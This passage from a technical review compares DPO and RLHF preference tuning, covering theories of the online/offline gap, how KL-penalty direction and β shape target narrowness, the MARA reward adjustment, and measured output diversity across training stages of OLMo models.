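The theories predict different ways to close the gap. If coverage is the problem, better-chosen stored responses or unlabelled samples for the penalty should help. If learning to write is the problem, a separate reward model should help even when all its training responses come from the starting policy.

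| Test | Coverage theory | Easier-checking theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add unlabelled fresh samples, with no reward model | Should help | No reason to help | HyPO beat DPO |
| Use one reward model to label either stored or fresh responses | Fresh responses should help | No reason for a difference | Fresh responses did much better in Lanchantin and colleagues' instruction runs |
| Use full-length responses that are hard to check | Fresh responses could still help | No online advantage | No advantage with ROUGE-L |
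| Train offline on shuffled data from an online run | Should nearly match online training | Should nearly match online training | Fell well short on three of Tang and colleagues' four data sets |

The second row suggests that easier checking cannot be the whole explanation, since both methods had a good reward model. In the comparison by Swamy and colleagues, the first online round used samples from the supervised model, so that round mainly measured the benefit of the reward model and of selecting from 25 samples. The two sets of experiments may therefore have found different benefits.

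The ROUGE-L result is weaker evidence for choosing between the theories than it appears in the table. Fresh samples need accurate labels to be useful, and the reward model was unlikely to predict ROUGE-L accurately. The coverage theory would therefore also predict a small gain.

The shuffled-data test is a problem for both theories, because neither explains why the order of the same labelled pairs should matter. The squeezing effect could explain this, but it isn't part of either theory.

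The two theories also differ on whether more data would close the gap. Under the easier-checking theory, the gap should vanish with unlimited preference pairs, because they would eventually determine the whole policy. Under the coverage theory, more pairs from the same narrow source would not help with responses that this source never produces. Swamy and colleagues found a steady gap of 10 to 12 points as they varied the size of the training set. They infer that closing the gap in summarisation would take far more pairs than were available, but poor coverage would also produce a lasting gap.

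Neither theory depends on DPO and RLHF using opposite KL directions to fit the target. In Song and colleagues' argument, the reverse KL is the penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), which matters because estimating it requires samples from the policy. Kim and colleagues' convergence bound holds for both directions of the KL divergence between the policy and the target. In the easier-checking theory, the policy can represent the target for the learned reward, so both directions have the same minimum.

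Among the cases Shi and colleagues consider, KL direction matters only when the policy cannot represent its target. RLHF then returns the policy with the smallest reverse KL to the target defined by the learned reward, while offline DPO returns a compromise that depends on the mix of preference pairs in its dataset.

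## Whether the outputs show mode-covering or mode-seeking

If DPO covered the target's modes and RLHF concentrated on only some of them, DPO models would give more varied answers than RLHF models of equal quality. Measurements on open models do not show this. Supervised fine-tuning usually removes the most variety, DPO removes some of what remains, and reinforcement learning after DPO changes little. None of these measurements compared the methods at equal reward and equal KL divergence from the reference model.

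The prediction also has a theoretical weakness. If the target is narrow, a policy that matches it gives nearly the same answer every time, whichever KL direction the training used.

### How narrow the target can be

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, work out how likely two responses are relative to each other under the target. Dividing the formula for π* at one response by the same formula at another cancels Z:

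π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = (π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂))·exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β)

If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, the target distribution with β = 0.1 makes the better one 2.7 times as likely as the other. With β = 0.001, a common setting in reinforcement learning, the factor is e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. The worse response then has effectively zero probability under the target, although it is almost as good.

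Suppose two correct answers earn the same reward and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.09 and 0.01. Because the rewards are equal, the exponential factor in their probability ratio is 1, so the ratio stays at 9 to 1 for every β. Lowering β takes probability away from wrong answers but doesn't make the rarer correct answer more likely relative to the common one.

A rarer response becomes as likely as a more common one only if its reward is higher by at least β times the logarithm of the ratio of their reference probabilities. For a ratio of 9 to 1 and β = 0.1, the reward must be 0.22 higher. GX-Chen and colleagues checked this rule in a simulation where the better of two good responses was also the rarer one. The rule predicted that the two would be equally likely at β = 0.13, and the trained policy switched from favoring the more common response at β = 0.15 to favoring the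 better one at β = 0.10.

A perfect fit in either KL direction matches the target distribution, and β affects how narrow that target is. Methods trained with different values of β can therefore differ in output variety even if they fit in the same direction. In the runs by Lanchantin and colleagues, for instance, GRPO had a much lower β than DPO.

### Why a forward-KL penalty is not a forward-KL fit

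Some researchers have tried to preserve variety by reversing the penalty in the RLHF objective:

J_fwd(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β·KL(π_ref‖π)

This penalty grows when the policy stops producing something that the reference model produces. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, if the reference model can produce at least one of the best responses, the optimum is

π_fwd(y) = β·π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is a different target from π*, but it can be narrow too. For two responses with equal reference probabilities and rewards of 1 and 0.9, the odds in favour of the better one are:

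| β | Reverse-KL penalty | Forward-KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |
| 0.001 | about 10⁴³ to 1 | 200 to 1 |

The forward-KL penalty gives a much less extreme split at low β but still leaves the second response with only 0.5% of the probability. When two rewards are equal, the denominators are too, so the forward-KL penalty also keeps the reference model's 9-to-1 ratio.

Training with this penalty does not fit its target by forward KL either. A forward-KL fit to a fixed target h raises each log π(y) with weight h(y). The gradient of J_fwd gives it the weight

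π(y)·r(y) + β·π_ref(y)

The first term contains the policy because the reward is still averaged over the policy's own responses. The weights therefore change with the policy, and GX-Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed target reproduces them except in trivial cases, such as when all rewards are equal. The penalty encourages the policy to cover whatever the reference model writes, good or bad, whereas a forward-KL fit to π* would encourage it to cover the good responses.

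### Training towards a broader target

GX-Chen and colleagues tested these ideas by asking Qwen2.5-3B for a random integer that was either 1 or 2. Both answers earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. With the ordinary objective, all but one run ended up giving only one of the two numbers. Most of these gave 1, which the starting model already gave more often.

The shape of the target explains only part of this result. The target keeps the starting model's ratio, so it cannot favour 2, and the runs that settled on 2 must have drifted away from it. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points to a likely cause: such objectives do not reward one split of probability among correct answers over another. If the KL penalty is weak, chance differences between batches can push the policy towards one answer. Once the policy rarely gives the other answer, it has almost no samples to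 relearn it from.

The remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose is mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), which changes the reward so that all good responses become equally likely under the target. In each batch, MARA takes the responses whose reward reaches a threshold and picks the one that the reference model finds most likely, z, as an anchor. Every response y above the threshold then receives the reward

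r(z) + β·(log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

In the example with probabilities of 0.09 and 0.01, the rarer answer gains a bonus of 0.22 at β = 0.1, which exactly cancels the disadvantage of its lower probability. Responses below the threshold keep their original rewards. On the number task, many models trained with MARA produced 1 and 2 about equally often, and their answers remained valid.

The gains on open-ended questions were less clear. The team trained Qwen3-1.7B on user prompts and scored it on new prompts with a second reward model. RLOO in the table is a version of REINFORCE whose baseline is the average reward of the other samples:

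| Training | Reward on new prompts | Distinct answers | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.41 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.50 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.51 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse-KL penalty | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.54 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward-KL penalty | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.57 | 0.193 |

The counts of distinct answers have standard errors of about 0.25, so most of the differences between them could be due to chance. MARA did not make the outputs more varied in meaning. In two drug-design tasks, it found about 4% more unique high-scoring molecules than the standard algorithm at the lower of two score thresholds, with similar structural variety.

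*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes mode collapse to the objective, and argues that a KL penalty only opposes the pressure to collapse. It proposes dividing each reward by the policy's current probability of producing that outcome, which makes the final outcome probabilities proportional to the rewards. If each update treats the divisor as a fixed number, the average update is a forward-KL fit to a target proportional to reward, even though all the samples come from the policy. On-policy training therefore need not produce narrow outputs.

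### Evidence for mass-covering penalties

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, present the strongest evidence that the type of penalty matters. They trained models on problems whose answers a program can check and measured success over many attempts, which often falls during such training even as single-attempt accuracy rises. They compared the usual reverse-KL penalty with two mode-covering (also called mass-covering) alternatives, forward KL and the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

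The next table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after training to write database queries. Bird is the benchmark closest to the training data, and Spider contains queries from other domains. The last column averages six mathematics tests with 8 to 64 attempts per problem. All figures are percentages of problems solved:

| Training | Bird, 1 attempt | Bird, 16 attempts | Spider, 1 attempt | Spider, 16 attempts | Mathematics |
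|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

On Bird, forward and reverse KL nearly tied. Forward KL did better on tasks unlike the training data, leading by 5.1 points on Spider and 12.5 on mathematics. This suggests that the penalty mainly prevented forgetting. Success over 16 attempts measures whether a model can still solve a problem, but not how many different solutions it writes. However, Li and colleagues also report that their forward-KL model used several styles of solution where the reverse-KL model used one.

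The forward-KL runs differed from the standard reverse-KL baseline in more than the penalty's direction. Before training, the initial model answered each problem eight times. Problems it solved at least six times went into a separate set, on which the policy trained only to stay close to stored correct answers. The other problems had no penalty. Training on the separate set amounts to supervised training on the stored answers, which Li and colleagues describe as rehearsal. The baseline had no rehearsal, so rehearsal alone could account for much of the difference in results.

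A better-controlled comparison used α-divergences, which lie between forward and reverse KL. As α rose from 0.2 to 0.8, moving the penalty towards forward KL, success over 16 attempts rose from 69.1% to 70.4% on Bird and from 80.1% to 83.6% on Spider. Forward KL scored higher still. All these runs used the same framework, so the trend is reasonable evidence that the choice of divergence matters. But the strength of the penalty matters too. Raising the Jensen-Shannon coefficient from 0.01 to 0.2 improved the Spider score from 80.8% to 84.1%, and the same coefficient doesn't necessarily give different divergences the same strength.

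Covering more of the initial model's behaviour can also reduce accuracy. When Li and colleagues applied the Jensen-Shannon penalty to every problem, success over 16 attempts reached 76.6% on Bird and 90.3% on Spider. Single-attempt accuracy fell to 57.4% and 71.8%, below that of GRPO on both benchmarks.

*Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) had earlier changed the penalty inside DPO. The method, f-DPO, derives a new loss from each choice of divergence. For forward KL, solving the formula for π_fwd for the reward gives

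r(y) = Λ − β·π_ref(y)/π_fwd(y)

Subtracting one reward from the other cancels Λ, just as it cancels β·log Z in ordinary DPO. The implicit reward becomes −β·π_ref(y)/π(y), which falls steeply when the policy makes a response much less likely than the reference model does.

In the f-DPO experiments, the usual reverse-KL penalty gave the best alignment but the least varied outputs, while forward KL gave the most varied. Every version was a form of DPO, so these differences cannot be due to the contrast between DPO and RLHF. As in the study by Li and colleagues, changing the penalty also changed the target, so the results do not show how DPO fits a given target.

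### Diversity after each stage of training

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* that in 2023 Kirk and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models to summarise text and found that RLHF with PPO reduced variety in both wording and meaning compared with supervised training. That finding doesn't show whether DPO has the same effect.

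Researchers can now measure variety after every training stage of open models with published checkpoints. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, sampled ten responses per prompt from four stages of OLMo 2 7B. They then measured how hard it was for a separate base model to predict the last response after seeing the other nine. Repetitive responses are easy to predict and score low. To keep gibberish from counting as variety, they multiplied the result by a measure of how plausible the responses were.

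Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 answers per prompt from 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B on 15 tasks. Their main measure is the average distance in meaning between answers, according to a sentence-embedding model. They followed two versions of Olmo 3: Think, which reasons at length before answering, and Instruct, which answers directly. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity. The two studies used different measures, so only comparisons within a row are safe:

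| Model and test | Supervised training | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, AlpacaEval prompts | −32 | −9 | −1 | 58 |
| OLMo 2, NoveltyBench prompts | −23 | −12 | −2 | 63 |
| Olmo 3 Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

DPO reduced diversity in all four rows of the table. This doesn't refute the forward-KL account, since a policy that covers its target will still become less varied if the target is narrower than the supervised model. Reinforcement learning changed diversity much less than DPO did in three of the rows, and in Olmo 3 Think it restored the diversity that DPO had removed.

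How much variety DPO removed depended heavily on the training before it. Think's supervised training imitated two teacher models and had already removed most of the variety, so DPO had little left to remove. Instruct's supervised data came from more sources and left more variety. The two versions also used somewhat different preference pairs, so the starting point may not explain the whole difference. Karouzos and colleagues attribute DPO's narrowing to a mode-seeking, reverse-KL objective, while Ji and colleagues label the same objective mode-covering and forward-KL.

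Some of the lost diversity consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct outputs, 83% of the decline remained on IFEval, but less than 10% remained on HumanEval, a programming test. A model's raw diversity score can therefore fall because it makes fewer mistakes.

In these models, reinforcement learning started from the DPO checkpoint and used different rewards, so the stage-by-stage figures also do not compare the two methods as alternatives. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage had no KL penalty, so it was not a reverse-KL fit to π*.

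Olmo 3 also has versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. They kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that on-policy training always concentrates outputs. But they improved much less than Think did. On GSM8K, they solved 50% to 61% of problems in one attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think.

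One comparison matched accuracy by switching off Think's reasoning, which left it solving about 49% of a set of algebra problems, the same as a version trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning alone. The reinforcement-learning version's correct answers were twice as diverse, and taking the most common of 16 answers raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think. DPO may not be responsible for these differences, because Think isn't normally used without reasoning and supervised training caused most of its narrowing.

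### DPO against reinforcement learning

Shypula and colleagues compared DPO and reinforcement learning on 108 open-ended programming tasks and 100 creative-writing prompts. Besides ordinary measures of variety, they used one that gives little or no credit for differences between poor outputs. For programs, it checks whether the code runs and whether two programs produce different results on the same inputs. For stories, it multiplies a language-model judge's ratings of difference by its ratings of quality.

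The figures below are effect sizes, which express a difference in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean that the models with reinforcement learning scored higher than the DPO models, and asterisks mark statistically significant differences:

| Measure | Programs | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | +0.10 | +0.51 |
| Variety of wording | −0.78* | +0.28 |
| Variety according to a neural model, ignoring quality | −0.01 | −0.40* |
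| Variety, taking quality into account | −0.14 | +0.59* |

DPO models wrote programs with more varied wording but no more varied behavior. In creative writing, DPO scored higher on variety when the measure ignored quality and lower when it included quality. These results give little support to the prediction that DPO outputs are more varied at equal quality.

They also don't cleanly compare the two methods. The team avoided pairing Tülu models with Meta's own Llama models because their training differed too much. This left the Tülu 3 family, where reinforcement learning again came after DPO, so the comparison measures the effect of adding reinforcement learning to a DPO model.

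Training models with each method from the same starting point would be more informative. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026), by the team behind the Olmo 3 measurements, included DPO, PPO, GRPO and two other methods. According to Karouzos and colleagues, it found that how developers adapted a model to a new domain mattered more than which preference objective they used.

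A fair comparison would also have to match how far each policy had moved from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues did this for reward in the original DPO paper by varying each method's penalty and plotting reward against KL. The same procedure would work for diversity, but the stage-by-stage studies compared finished checkpoints with the same sampling settings, without matching reward or KL.

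If RLHF models proved less varied in a matched test, the cause could be the KL direction or on-policy sampling. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a feedback loop in online training, where a model that becomes less varied generates less varied training data. This loop would affect online DPO as well as PPO, and it can occur without any change to the loss or the target.

Kim and colleagues' comparison of DPO and EXO comes closest to testing the effect of KL direction at equal quality. The two methods had similar win rates and trained on the same stored pairs, so there was no feedback loop from on-policy sampling. DPO's responses were more varied, as the forward-KL account predicts, but EXO's sharper target could also explain the difference.
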